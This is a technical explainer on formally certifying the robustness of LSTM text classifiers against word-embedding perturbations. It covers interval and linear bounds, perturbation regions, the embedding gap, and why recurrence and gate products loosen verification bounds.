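# Certified robustness of LSTM text classifiers under perturbations of word embeddings

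## Text classifiers built on LSTMs, and what a robustness certificate states

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a film review. One long-established design uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent neural network that processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a numerical summary of the earlier words. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a given trained classifier's prediction for a given input stays the same under every change to that input within a stated region.

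Transformers, which relate all the words of a text to one another instead of processing them in order, have replaced LSTMs as the standard tool for language, including in the large language models that most people use. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs are still useful for sequences, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, count language, speech and time series among the tasks that suit them. They also observe that verification research has focused mainly on feed-forward networks, in which numbers pass from input to output without loops.

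### From words to class scores

A network computes with numbers, so it first replaces each word with its word embedding, a vector of real numbers stored in a table with one entry for each word in the vocabulary. A sentence of $T$ words becomes a sequence of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Words with similar uses tend to have embeddings that lie close together. The network accepts any vector as input, but only the vectors in the table correspond to words.

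Between words the LSTM keeps two vectors of equal length, the cell state $c$ and the hidden state $h$. At word $t$ it combines the embedding $x_t$ with the two states left over from the previous word, in six equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f\,[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i\,[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_i) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c\,[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_c) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o\,[h_{t-1}, x_t] + b_o) \\
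c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $[h_{t-1}, x_t]$ is the previous hidden state concatenated with the new embedding. Each $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and each $b$ is a vector of learned constants, and the LSTM reuses them at every word. The sigmoid function $\sigma(v) = 1/(1+e^{-v})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication of two vectors.

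The forget gate $f_t$ sets what fraction of the old cell state survives. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is new material computed from the current word, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell state. The output gate $o_t$ then sets how much of the cell state shows in the hidden state. Take a single unit whose old cell state is 1, with a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.2, a candidate of −0.5 and an output gate of 0.5. The new cell state is 0.9 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = 0.8, and the new hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.8), or about 0.33. (The last two equations multiply one changing quantity by another. These gate products cause most of the trouble for a verifier.)

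Real classifiers of this kind are small by current standards. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) trained a film-review classifier with 128 LSTM units on 300-dimensional word embeddings. Each of its four weight matrices therefore has 128 rows and 428 columns, and the whole cell has about 220,000 learned parameters.

A final layer turns hidden states into one score per class, $z = W_z h + b_z$. Some designs feed it the hidden state after the last word, as does *POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019), the first verifier to give guarantees for LSTMs. Alzantot's group instead averaged the outputs over all the words. Many classifiers then apply softmax to convert the scores to probabilities. Softmax never changes which class ranks highest, so a verifier can work with the scores directly. With two classes, a single score is enough, and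 its sign determines the predicted class.

Small changes of wording can change that answer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained an LSTM on about 2,000 film reviews and then searched for edits that would make it err. One review read "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." Replacing "I" with "Excellent" made the classifier get it wrong. To find such edits, they computed how the output responds to each coordinate of a word's embedding, which gives the direction that most weakens the current prediction. They then picked the dictionary word whose embedding lay closest to that direction. Changing an average of about 9 words in reviews of about 71 words made the classifier wrong on every review in the training set.

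Alzantot and colleagues searched for word substitutions that reverse a classifier's prediction, allowing only near-synonyms that fit the context, such as "horrific" for "terrible". This excludes substitutions like the one in "Excellent wouldn't rent this one", which is ungrammatical and adds a sentiment of its own. The search still reversed the prediction on 97% of 1,000 reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly, changing 14.7% of the words on average. When 20 volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, 92.3% of their responses still matched the original sentiment.

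### What a certificate states

An attack needs to find only one bad input, whereas a certificate has to cover every input in a region. Write $X$ for the sequence of embeddings of one sentence, $y$ for its true class, and $R(X)$ for the perturbation region, the set of changed inputs under consideration. For now, let $R(X)$ be a box in which each coordinate of each embedding may move by at most some amount $\varepsilon$. The certificate is the statement

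$$
z_y(X') - z_k(X') > 0 \quad \text{for every } X' \in R(X) \text{ and every class } k \neq y.
$$

A robustness certificate guarantees that the true class has the highest score for every input in a specified region around a sentence's word embeddings. The guarantee holds only for that sentence, region and trained network, so each sentence in the test set must be certified separately.

The box contains infinitely many points, so testing them one by one cannot prove the statement. Instead, a verifier computes a provable lower bound on the score gap for each rival class over the whole box. If all of these bounds are positive, the certificate holds.

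A cruder check bounds each class score separately. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a two-class example. If the first score must lie between 0.1 and 0.2 and the second between 0.3 and 0.4, the second class wins for every allowed perturbation. If the second range is instead 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap and the check fails. The second class may still always win, because the two scores could rise and fall together without crossing. Bounding the difference between the scores directly can account for this dependence.

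### Bounding a single sigmoid

Verifiers for LSTMs enclose nonlinear functions in two ways. A single sigmoid whose input $v$ can take any value from 0 to 2 illustrates both.

Interval bounds use only the two ends of the range. The sigmoid always increases, so its smallest value there is σ(0) = 0.5 and its largest is σ(2), about 0.881. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes such a pair for every neuron, from the input to the class scores. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice, but it does not record which $v$ produced which output.

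Linear relaxation keeps that connection. It replaces the curve by one straight line below it and another above it. Between 0 and 2 the sigmoid bends downward, so the chord joining its two end points lies below the curve, and the tangent at the middle, $v = 1$, lies above it. With the coefficients rounded outward for safety, this gives

$$
0.5 + 0.19\,v \;\le\; \sigma(v) \;\le\; 0.535 + 0.197\,v .
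$$

At any given $v$ these lines are less than 0.05 apart. The interval is 0.38 wide throughout.

For example, suppose a small classifier's score gap is σ(v) − 0.2v − 0.4, with v between 0 and 2. Interval bounds take the smallest sigmoid value, 0.5, and subtract the largest value of 0.2v, which is 0.4, and the constant 0.4. The result is −0.3, so the proof fails. This bound is too loose because the smallest sigmoid value occurs at $v = 0$ and the largest subtraction at $v = 2$, and no single input can produce both. Replacing the sigmoid with the lower line gives 0.1 − 0.01v, which is at least 0.08 on this range, so the proof succeeds. This bound is close to the true minimum of about 0.081.

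The choice of lines takes more care when the range straddles zero, since the sigmoid bends upward on the left and downward on the right. Between −2 and 2 the chord crosses the curve and bounds it on neither side. One remedy is to start the upper line at the left end of the curve and tilt it until it just touches the curve on the right, near $v = 0.92$. The lower line is the mirror image, starting from the right end. The result is

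$$
0.472 + 0.204\,v \;\le\; \sigma(v) \;\le\; 0.528 + 0.204\,v ,
$$

a band 0.056 wide, against 0.76 for the interval. The function tanh has the same S shape and yields to the same construction.

In both cases the lines depend on the range of $v$, so a verifier must bound the input to each activation before choosing the lines for that activation, as Ko and colleagues explain. A loose range early in the network leads to looser lines later.

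### Soundness, incompleteness and failed proofs

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust. Both methods above are sound because the number they compute never exceeds the true smallest gap. However, the proofs in this line of work usually assume exact real numbers, while computers round. Albarghouthi points to research showing that a network verified under that assumption may still not be robust at the bit level.

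A verifier is incomplete if it may fail to certify an input that is in fact robust. Interval bounds failed this way in the example, giving a lower bound of −0.3 for a gap that never drops below 0.08. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, distinguish complete verifiers, which prove or refute every query, from incomplete ones, which return either a proof or "unknown". Complete methods scale poorly, and many of them depend on piecewise-linear activations, such as the rectified linear unit max(0, v). The usual verifiers for LSTMs are incomplete because LSTMs use sigmoid and tanh, which are not piecewise linear. These verifiers are faster but fail to certify some robust inputs.

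An input may be robust even when a verifier fails to prove it. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* with a toy LSTM cell that has two outputs and one input number, which may vary from −1.2 to 1.2. The second output should stay above the first. Their initial lower bound on the difference was −0.11, which is too low to prove this. They then adjusted the linear bounds inside the cell, without changing the cell or its input range, and obtained 0.01, which certifies the whole range. Calculating directly from the cell's equations gives a real minimum of about 0.10, at the upper end of the range. Both bounds were correct, but only the second was tight enough to certify the cell. Showing that an input is not robust requires a specific changed input that the classifier gets wrong.

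### Certified radius and certified accuracy

One of the two forms of published results is the certified radius, the largest perturbation size $\varepsilon$ for which the verifier proves that the prediction for a given input cannot change. Ko and colleagues find it by binary search, raising $\varepsilon$ when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails.

The radius depends on the verifier as well as on the network. In the sigmoid example, with $v$ varying around 1, interval bounds certify a radius of about 0.32. Linear relaxation certifies about 1.68, which is also where the score gap actually reaches zero. The two match exactly only because the smallest gap happens to be at the end of the range, where the lower line touches the curve. We can't tell from a small certified radius alone whether the classifier is fragile or the verifier is weak.

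The certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius. An attack that finds a misclassified input gives an upper bound, because the true radius can be no larger than the distance to that input.

Certified accuracy is the share of inputs in a test set that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust over a perturbation region fixed in advance. Some papers report other figures. Ryou and colleagues test only inputs that the network already classifies correctly, and Casadio and colleagues report the percentage of regions that a verifier proves robust. Such figures can be higher than certified accuracy. For example, if a network classifies 80% of inputs correctly and a verifier certifies 90% of those, the certified accuracy is 72%.

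A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of inputs on which it stays correct under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on this share, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, since a stronger search might find errors that the first one missed. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) reports both numbers for LSTMs on 1,000 film reviews, using IBP as the verifier and allowing words to be replaced with similar ones.

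| Training of the LSTM | Certified accuracy (lower bound) | Accuracy under attack (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| With randomly altered copies of the reviews added | 0.0% | 33.0% |
| To make the IBP proofs succeed | 63.0% | 64.7% |

For the last model, the two bounds nearly meet, and only 17 of the 1,000 reviews remain undecided. The standard model is fragile, because the attack alone reduces its accuracy to 6.9%. The true robust accuracy of the model in the middle row could be anywhere from zero to 33%, and neither the attack nor the interval bounds can narrow that range.

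## From changed words to regions of embedding space

Replacing a word changes its vector from one entry in the embedding table to another, but almost all the vectors in the region a verifier covers correspond to no word. How useful a certificate is depends on the choice of region, because a region that is too small leaves out edits people actually make, while one that is too large includes vectors for which a good classifier should change its answer.

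### The number of possible edits

The direct approach, without regions, would be to run the classifier on every edited text. Jia and colleagues counted how many texts that would take. They gave each word of a film review a set of allowed substitutes, drawn from its eight nearest neighbours among "counter-fitted" vectors, which keep words of opposite meaning far apart. The classifier uses different vectors. They then used a language model, which estimates how probable a piece of text is, to remove substitutes that fitted badly with the six words on either side.

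Under these rules, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has $10^{31}$ variants, and the maximum is $10^{271}$. Just 33 words with eight alternatives each give $10^{31}$ variants. Checking that many at a billion per second would take about 300 trillion years.

Giving neighbouring words the same vector means that swapping them leaves the input unchanged, but it can also merge words with opposite meanings. Neighbours have other neighbours, so all words connected through a series of neighbours must share one vector. When Jia and colleagues merged their 50,000-word vocabulary this way, 19,122 words fell into a single class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that treats these four as the same word is very robust but useless for sentiment analysis. Another 24,389 words had no neighbours, so merging left them unchanged.

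The substitution sets also include words that are only loosely synonymous. Attacks that stayed within these sets replaced "worst" with "toughest", "bad" with "wicked" and "beautiful movie" with "handsome movie". The language model checks each substitute with the rest of the sentence unchanged, so substitutes that are acceptable individually can produce nonsense together. A certificate for the full set of combinations also has to cover such text, including an altered review that contains the words "I figured it was unthinkable how the am it".

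Still, Jia and colleagues fixed every set in advance from the original sentence, which gives a verifier the definite collection of texts it needs. In the earlier attack by Alzantot and colleagues, the words allowed at one position depended on the edits already made elsewhere, and the search could replace the same word repeatedly until its meaning had drifted.

### Balls, boxes and hulls

Let $x_t$ be the vector of the original word at position $t$, $\phi(w)$ the vector of any word $w$, and $S_t$ the set of words allowed at position $t$, including the original.

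A **norm ball around one word** lets a single vector move and holds the others still:

$$
\{X' : \|x'_t - x_t\|_p \le \varepsilon,\;\; x'_s = x_s \text{ for } s \neq t\}.
$$

The subscript $p$ sets how distance is measured. With $p = 2$, distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ball is round. With $p = \infty$, distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, and the ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$.

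**Balls around all words at once** let every vector move. For $p = \infty$, this gives the box used above to define a certificate. For $p = 2$, each word can have its own radius, or all words can share one limit on their total change. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses a shared limit, joining the vectors of the selected words into one vector and limiting its total change. Separate balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around $T$ words allow a total change of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{T}$, so the same $\varepsilon$ can describe regions of very different size.

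The **substitution box** is the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains all the allowed words. For each coordinate $j$ its limits are

$$
\ell_{t,j} = \min_{w \in S_t} \phi(w)_j, \qquad u_{t,j} = \max_{w \in S_t} \phi(w)_j .
$$

Its width differs from word to word and from coordinate to coordinate. For a word without substitutes it shrinks to a point.

The **convex hull** is the smallest convex region that contains the allowed words. It consists of all their weighted averages:

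$$
\Big\{ \sum_{w \in S_t} \lambda_w\, \phi(w) \;:\; \lambda_w \ge 0,\; \sum_{w \in S_t} \lambda_w = 1 \Big\}.
$$

The embeddings of the allowed words lie in their convex hull, the hull lies in the box, and the box lies in a cube around the original word's embedding if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. A robustness proof for a larger region therefore holds for every region inside it. If the proof fails for the larger region, the classifier may still be robust on the smaller ones.

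The hull fits best, but computing its faces takes many steps. Casadio and colleagues put the number of steps for $p$ points in $m$ dimensions on the order of $p^{m/2}$, which is nearly five trillion for seven points in 30 dimensions. Interval bound propagation needs a box anyway. A verifier whose final bound is a linear function of the input doesn't need the faces. A linear function on a hull takes its smallest value at a corner, and every corner is a word, so the verifier only has to evaluate the bound at each allowed word.

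### Five words in the plane

Suppose the embedding has two coordinates and the sentence is the single word "good", which has four allowed substitutes. The coordinates below are invented, and the classifier's score gap is $1 - x_1 + x_2$.

| Word | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| good (original) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| decent | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| fine | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| great | 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
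| superb | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The classifier is right on all five words. Their hull is a thin parallelogram of area 2 along the diagonal. The gap is linear, so its minimum over the hull is the smallest value in the table, 0.5, and the proof succeeds.

The substitution box runs from 0 to 4 in both coordinates and has an area of 16, so seven eighths of it lies outside the hull. The proof fails because the gap is −3 at the corner (4, 0). That corner combines the first coordinate of "superb" with the second coordinate of "decent", and no word has that embedding. A better verifier would not help, because the box includes that corner and the gap there is negative.

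Turning the axes by 45 degrees before drawing the box helps a great deal. The new box follows the diagonal and has an area of 4, and its smallest gap is again 0.5. The amount of empty space in a box therefore depends on how the embedding happens to lie relative to the axes.

For a cube around "good", the gap stays positive only while $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5. The nearest substitutes, "fine" and "great", each differ from "good" by 1.5 in one coordinate, so the largest cube that a verifier could certify contains no word except "good", although all four substitutes are safe.

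With real embeddings, even more of the box is empty space. The hull of nine word vectors in 300 dimensions has at most eight dimensions, so it has no 300-dimensional volume, while a box with nonzero width in every coordinate does. Jia and colleagues dealt with this by adding a trainable layer that reshapes the fixed word vectors before the box is drawn. They compared box widths before and after this layer in a convolutional classifier, adjusting for the overall spread of each coordinate. After training for certifiability, the layer narrowed the boxes for 78.2% of the words with neighbours, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

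### What a norm ball means in words

What a certified radius says about wording depends on which words lie within that distance.

La Malfa and colleagues computed certified radii using GloVe, a popular table of word vectors based on how often words occur together. They scaled every coordinate to run from 0 to 1, so in 50 dimensions the diameter of the embedding is $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. On a set of short news items, the average certified radius for changing one word was 0.013.

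They also searched up to 1,000 or 10,000 of each word's nearest neighbours for a replacement that changed the predicted class. The closest one was on average 0.679 of the diameter away, but this figure is inflated because they counted the full diameter whenever the search found nothing. If their per-word success rate of 34.0% is the share of words with a successful replacement, the failed searches contribute 0.660 to the average. Dividing the remaining 0.019 by 34.0% puts the successful replacements at an average of about 0.056 of the diameter, or 0.4 in the units of the radius. That is roughly 30 times the certified radius. The same calculation for a set of film-review sentences gives a factor of about seven.

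These are distances to harmful words, and harmless ones could be closer, so the distances don't show how many words lie within 0.013 of the original. A crude calculation suggests that few do. If GloVe's 400,003 words were spread evenly through the 50-dimensional unit cube, each would have a cell with sides of 0.77, whereas a cube with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ has sides of 0.02. Real word vectors cluster, so true neighbours are closer than this, but the calculation doesn't show how much closer.

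A certified ball can also be large enough to contain every word in the vocabulary. With a 10-dimensional embedding trained together with a convolutional classifier, La Malfa and colleagues found words in IMDB reviews whose certified radius exceeded the diameter of the embedding. Replacing such a word with any of the 88,587 words in the vocabulary cannot change the prediction.

The embedding also determines which words enter a ball first as it grows. In GloVe, "good" and "bad" can be close neighbours because both fit after "the movie was". A ball around "good" that is wide enough to include "great" may therefore also include "bad", and then no accurate sentiment classifier can be certified robust over that ball. Counter-fitting the vectors can reduce this problem. In a news classifier with a five-dimensional embedding, it about doubled the average certified radius, from 0.072 to 0.145, but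 with 50-dimensional GloVe vectors the radius rose only from 0.040 to 0.043.

One advantage of norm balls is that they need no predefined list of substitutions. The certificate covers any slang term or misspelling in the embedding table whose vector lies inside the ball. The hypothetical attacker is also stronger than a real one, because it can set each coordinate separately to values that no word has. A classifier that withstands this attacker therefore withstands every word inside the ball. A radius is also a single number, which makes it easy to compare verifiers on the same network or words within the same text. In one positive review, La Malfa and colleagues found a small radius for the inconspicuous word "many", and they confirmed by search that replacing it with "worst" turned the prediction negative.

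The argument against norm balls also comes from the freedom they give the attacker, who can choose vectors that match no word. A certificate can fail because of such vectors, and it can succeed over a ball that contains no other word. Real synonyms may lie outside the ball, as "fine" and "great" did in the example. A proof over a substitution box or hull is more informative about changes in wording, as long as the word list is sensible. Norm balls are better suited to comparing verifiers, where using the same region matters more than what the region represents. None of these regions covers inserted or deleted words, because all of them keep the number of words fixed.

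### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues (Cambridge University Press, April 2025) call this mismatch between geometry and language the embedding gap. In the narrow sense, the term means that most vectors correspond to no sentence, even though every sentence has a vector. They also use it more broadly, for instance when an embedding places sentences with different meanings close together.

The measurements of the gap come from feed-forward networks. A transformer turned each sentence into one vector, which was reduced to 30 numbers and classified by a small network with 128 hidden units. One classifier had to recognise questions about whether the speaker is a robot, and the other medical queries. The gap also exists for an LSTM that reads a separate vector for each word, but the percentages do not carry over to it.

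Two measures describe what the regions contain and supplement the share of regions that a verifier proves robust. *Generalisability* is the share of a set of altered sentences, assumed to keep the right class, whose vectors fall inside the regions. *Embedding error* is the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class.

They compared cubes around the original sentences with what they call semantic subspaces. To build one, they alter a sentence in several ways, embed all the versions and draw a box around the resulting points. For "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" the word-level alterations include dropping a word, repeating one, and changing the word order or tense. Other boxes come from typing errors, or from rephrasings by Polyjuice, a language model built to produce variations of a sentence. Before drawing any box, they rotate the data so that its main directions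 of spread line up with the axes, as in the two-dimensional example.

The table gives results for networks with ordinary training. ERAN is an incomplete verifier and Marabou a complete one.

| Task | Region | Verified by ERAN | Verified by Marabou | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | not given | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
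| Robot questions | Boxes from word-level changes | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical queries | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical queries | Boxes from rephrasings | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

ERAN verified almost all of the small cubes for the medical task, but only 10 of 11,209 altered sentences fell inside them, so the high success rate is weak evidence of robustness to such alterations. Cubes ten times as wide contain many more altered sentences, but ERAN could verify hardly any of those cubes.

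The boxes from rephrasings do better on both measures. ERAN verified ten times as many of them as of the wider cubes, even though their average volume is about 200 times larger. A box that follows the directions in which sentences vary evidently avoids much of the space where the classifier changes its prediction. A closer fit helped again when the group replaced boxes with zonotopes, shapes formed by adding line segments around a centre. On a medical network trained for robustness, a third verifier, CORA, verified 55.73% of the zonotopes and 29.10% of the boxes.

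The last column of the table is less impressive than it looks because it counts sentences in all the regions, including regions that no verifier could certify. The altered sentences also came from the same kinds of automatic changes used to build the semantic boxes, which favors those boxes over the cubes.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues counted only sentences inside verified regions. They combined typing errors, word-level changes and rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna, removed versions whose vectors had moved too far from the original, and trained the networks against the worst points they could find in each box. Marabou then verified 73.47% of the medical regions, and the verified regions contained 70.6% of the altered sentences. For robot questions, the figures were 21.89% and 21.65%.

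Many of those sentences may not have been new. The study uses the same formula to define the sentences it counts and the sentences it draws the boxes around. In all seven medical runs, the share of sentences covered is within three percentage points of the share of regions verified, as we would expect if the two sets are mostly the same. The result is better evidence that the boxes can be verified than that they capture unfamiliar phrasings.

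Embedding errors were rare. At most 3 of 3,400 regions for robot questions contained a sentence of the wrong class, and no medical region did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", an altered version of a question that the dataset does not count as asking about robots. The verifier had correctly proved that the network would treat every point in that region as a robot question, so the network misclassified this sentence.

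The alterations can also change a sentence's class. Two people judged a sample of sentence pairs. For Vicuna's rephrasings of robot questions, one judge found the original label still correct in 78% of cases and the other in 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Vicuna also rephrased the medical query "Hair loss!" as "Baldness is upon thee!", which keeps the topic but is unlikely wording for a patient.

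Part of this uncertainty disappears for an LSTM on word embeddings, because its vocabulary is finite. A program can list every word in the embedding table whose vector lies inside a given ball or box, whereas nobody can list every sentence that falls inside a region of sentence space.

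## Why an LSTM is harder to verify than a feed-forward network

Ko and colleagues note that finding the exact robustness radius is NP-hard even for feed-forward networks built from rectified linear units, so practical verifiers compute lower bounds on it instead. These bounds can become loose in more ways in an LSTM, because perturbed words keep entering the network, the state carries looseness forward from earlier steps, and the gates multiply quantities that vary together.

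### New input at every word

A feed-forward network receives its whole input at the first layer, and verification methods before POPQORN generally assumed this. Unrolling an LSTM over a sentence of $T$ words gives a feed-forward network with $T$ copies of the same cell, but each copy also receives a new word. At word $t$, the verifier must account for every possible state from the earlier words combined with every permitted version of $x_t$.

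Taken alone, this is mostly a matter of bookkeeping. Ko and colleagues bound each class score by a linear function of all the embeddings, with a separate vector of coefficients $a_t$ for each word. If every word may move within a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, the upper bound on the score is

$$
(\text{value of the linear function at the original sentence}) + \varepsilon \sum_{t=1}^{T} \|a_t\|_q .
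$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ depends on the shape of the ball. For a cube it is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and for a round ball the ordinary length of the vector. If only one word may change, only that word's term remains, and the verifier can compute the state before that word exactly. The change then passes through every copy of the cell from that word onward, which means one copy for the last word and all of them for the first.

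*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) certified simple recurrent networks without gates against changes to one frame or to all frames. The networks classified handwritten digits presented as a sequence of frames. For a network with two frames, the average certified radius was 0.0157 when only the most sensitive frame could change and 0.0126 when both could. For a network with 14 frames, it fell from 0.0270 to 0.0127. If all 14 frames mattered equally and their effects added up, the radius would have dropped to a fourteenth, so a few frames probably account for most of the network's sensitivity. These runs were preliminary, and one seven-frame network had a larger average radius when every frame could change than when only the most sensitive one could, which should not happen on the same inputs.

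### State that feeds back into itself

The hidden state after one word is an input to the next copy of the cell, so any slack in its bounds goes back in too. A state of two numbers is enough to show how quickly this can get out of hand. Suppose each word turns the state by 45 degrees around the origin, without stretching it and without adding anything new:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} h_1' \\ h_2' \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} h_1 \\ h_2 \end{pmatrix}.
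$$

At the start, each of the two numbers in the state may lie anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, so the possible states fill a square whose corners are 0.0141 from the centre. Rotating a state does not change its distance from the centre, so neither number can exceed 0.0141 in magnitude, however long the sentence is.

Interval bounds, by contrast, grow at every word. Each new number is a sum or difference of the two old ones divided by √2, so its largest possible value is (0.01 + 0.01)/√2, or 0.0141. That bound is correct, but the true set is now a square standing on one corner, so the box around it has four empty corners. The next step rotates the whole box, including the empty corners, and the box needed to hold the result has a half-width of 0.02. The true set is by then an upright square of half-width 0.01 again. The box's half-width grows by a factor of √2 per word, reaching 0.32 after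 ten words, which is 32 times too wide, and 29 after 23 words.

This is the wrapping effect, which *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) describes as the overestimation that comes from enclosing a set in a simple shape. The overestimation compounds when each enclosure is the starting point for the next. When the same matrix $A$ acts at every step, its spectral radius gives the long-run growth rate of the true states. The growth rate of the intervals depends instead on $|A|$, the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. In the example, the rate is 1 for the true states and 1.41 for the intervals. The intervals grow faster because taking absolute values removes the minus sign that keeps the true states small.

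Interval bounds can grow exponentially with the number of words even when the state shrinks at every word. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give an example in which each update rotates the state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a new input of size at most $\varepsilon$. The true state stays within $4.7\varepsilon$ of the origin, but the interval half-width after $t$ words is $2.5\varepsilon(1.2^t - 1)$, or $13\varepsilon$ after ten words and $163\varepsilon$ after 23.

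They also trained two networks in which every part of the state rotates and shrinks by a fixed amount per word, and ran them on film reviews of up to 512 words. For a tiny perturbation, the interval bound on the score gap fell by about $10^{65}$ times as much as the gap's actual sensitivity would justify. Using disks instead of boxes on the same weights and reviews reduced that factor to between 5,000 and 6,500, because a disk doesn't change shape when it rotates. The rest of the network can still add enough slack to loosen the bound by a factor of several thousand.

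An LSTM's interval bounds cannot grow without limit like this, because every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1, but they can still widen to cover much of that range. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units and constant gates whose true states stay within a region of size proportional to $\varepsilon$. Its interval box nevertheless settles at a width of at least 0.94, out of a possible 2, for every positive $\varepsilon$. The width comes from a recurrent weight matrix with entries of both signs, as in the rotation, and not from gate products, since the gates are constant.

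Trained networks behave similarly to the constructed one. On IMDB reviews, Xie and Alanwar's LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs, a related design with fewer gates) damp small disturbances along the median review, but the interval widths grow along the same text, at rates that work out to a factor of 1.17 to 2.3 per word. At such rates, if the perturbation is ten times smaller, the box takes only about 3 to 14 more words to reach the same width. Their networks had two layers of width 64, so the exact rates may not carry over to other sizes.

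Back-substitution avoids wrapping in the linear parts of a network. It would combine the ten turns into a single matrix before computing any bound, and get the correct half-width of 0.01. It cannot avoid the slack between a curve and the lines that enclose it, which also passes from word to word. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe how this slack builds up in recurrent networks without gates. They reduce it by splitting the range of a neuron at zero and verifying the two parts separately. Among the neurons they select, they split those at early words first, because a tighter bound there improves every later one. They cannot split every neuron, since the number of cases doubles with each split.

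The slack also grows faster than the ranges do. For the sigmoid, the chord and tangent construction used earlier leaves a gap of up to 0.047 on the range from 0 to 2, but only 0.012 on the range from 0.5 to 1.5, which is half as wide. Doubling the width of a range therefore makes the enclosure about four times looser, and the looser enclosure further widens the ranges at the next word.

### A cell state with no ceiling

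An LSTM keeps its hidden state between −1 and 1, but its cell state has no such fixed bound. The forget gate, input gate and candidate all have absolute values below 1, so the absolute value of a cell-state unit can grow by up to 1 per word. After 23 words, the unit's value could be anywhere between −23 and 23.

A large cell state magnifies uncertainty in the forget gate. Suppose the cell state lies within $r$ of a central value $m$. Let the forget gate have upper limit $\bar f$ and half-width $s$, and let the new material have half-width $u$. The new cell state then has an interval half-width of at most

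$$
\bar f\, r + s\,|m| + u .
$$

If a forget gate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, its product with a cell state of exactly 1 has a range 0.1 wide, while its product with a cell state of exactly 20 has a range 2 wide, from 16 to 18. The hidden state barely changes across this wider range, since tanh(16) and tanh(18) are both practically 1. But the next forget gate multiplies the cell state before tanh is applied, so the wider range becomes one side of the rectangle over which the verifier must bound the new product.

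For the intervals to grow exponentially, there has to be a loop in which the hidden state helps set the gates, the gates change the cell state, and the cell state produces the next hidden state. The cell state alone doesn't cause this growth. If the forget gate never exceeds 0.9 and each word adds a fixed amount to the interval's half-width, the half-width settles at no more than ten times that amount.

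### Products of two changing quantities

Every activation discussed so far is a curve in the plane, and simple formulas give the best straight lines above and below it. For a rectified linear unit with input $v$ between −1 and 1, the upper line is $0.5v + 0.5$, which runs from (−1, 0) to (1, 1). Sigmoid and tanh need more cases, but each case uses a chord or a tangent.

An LSTM also has to multiply, and it does so three times per unit at every word:

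$$
\sigma(x)\cdot y \;\;\text{(forget gate and old cell state)}, \qquad
\sigma(x)\cdot\tanh(y) \;\;\text{(input gate and candidate; output gate and new cell state)}.
$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the inputs to each function. The result is a surface over a rectangle of possible $(x, y)$ values, and the verifier must bound it with one plane below and another above.

Even the multiplication alone leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounding planes, whichever planes are chosen. Let $p$ be a gate value between 0.4 and 0.6, and let $q$ lie between −1 and 1. The product $pq$ equals 0.6 and −0.4 at one pair of opposite corners of this rectangle, and 0.4 and −0.6 at the other pair. A plane's height at the centre is the average of its heights at two opposite corners. The upper plane must be at least as high as the product at the first pair of corners, so its height at the centre is at least 0.1. Similarly,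 the second pair limits the lower plane to at most −0.1 at the centre. Any two valid planes are therefore at least 0.2 apart there, although the true product is 0. If either factor were fixed, the product would be linear in the other and the planes could match it exactly. If both ranges were twice as wide, the gap would be at least four times as large.

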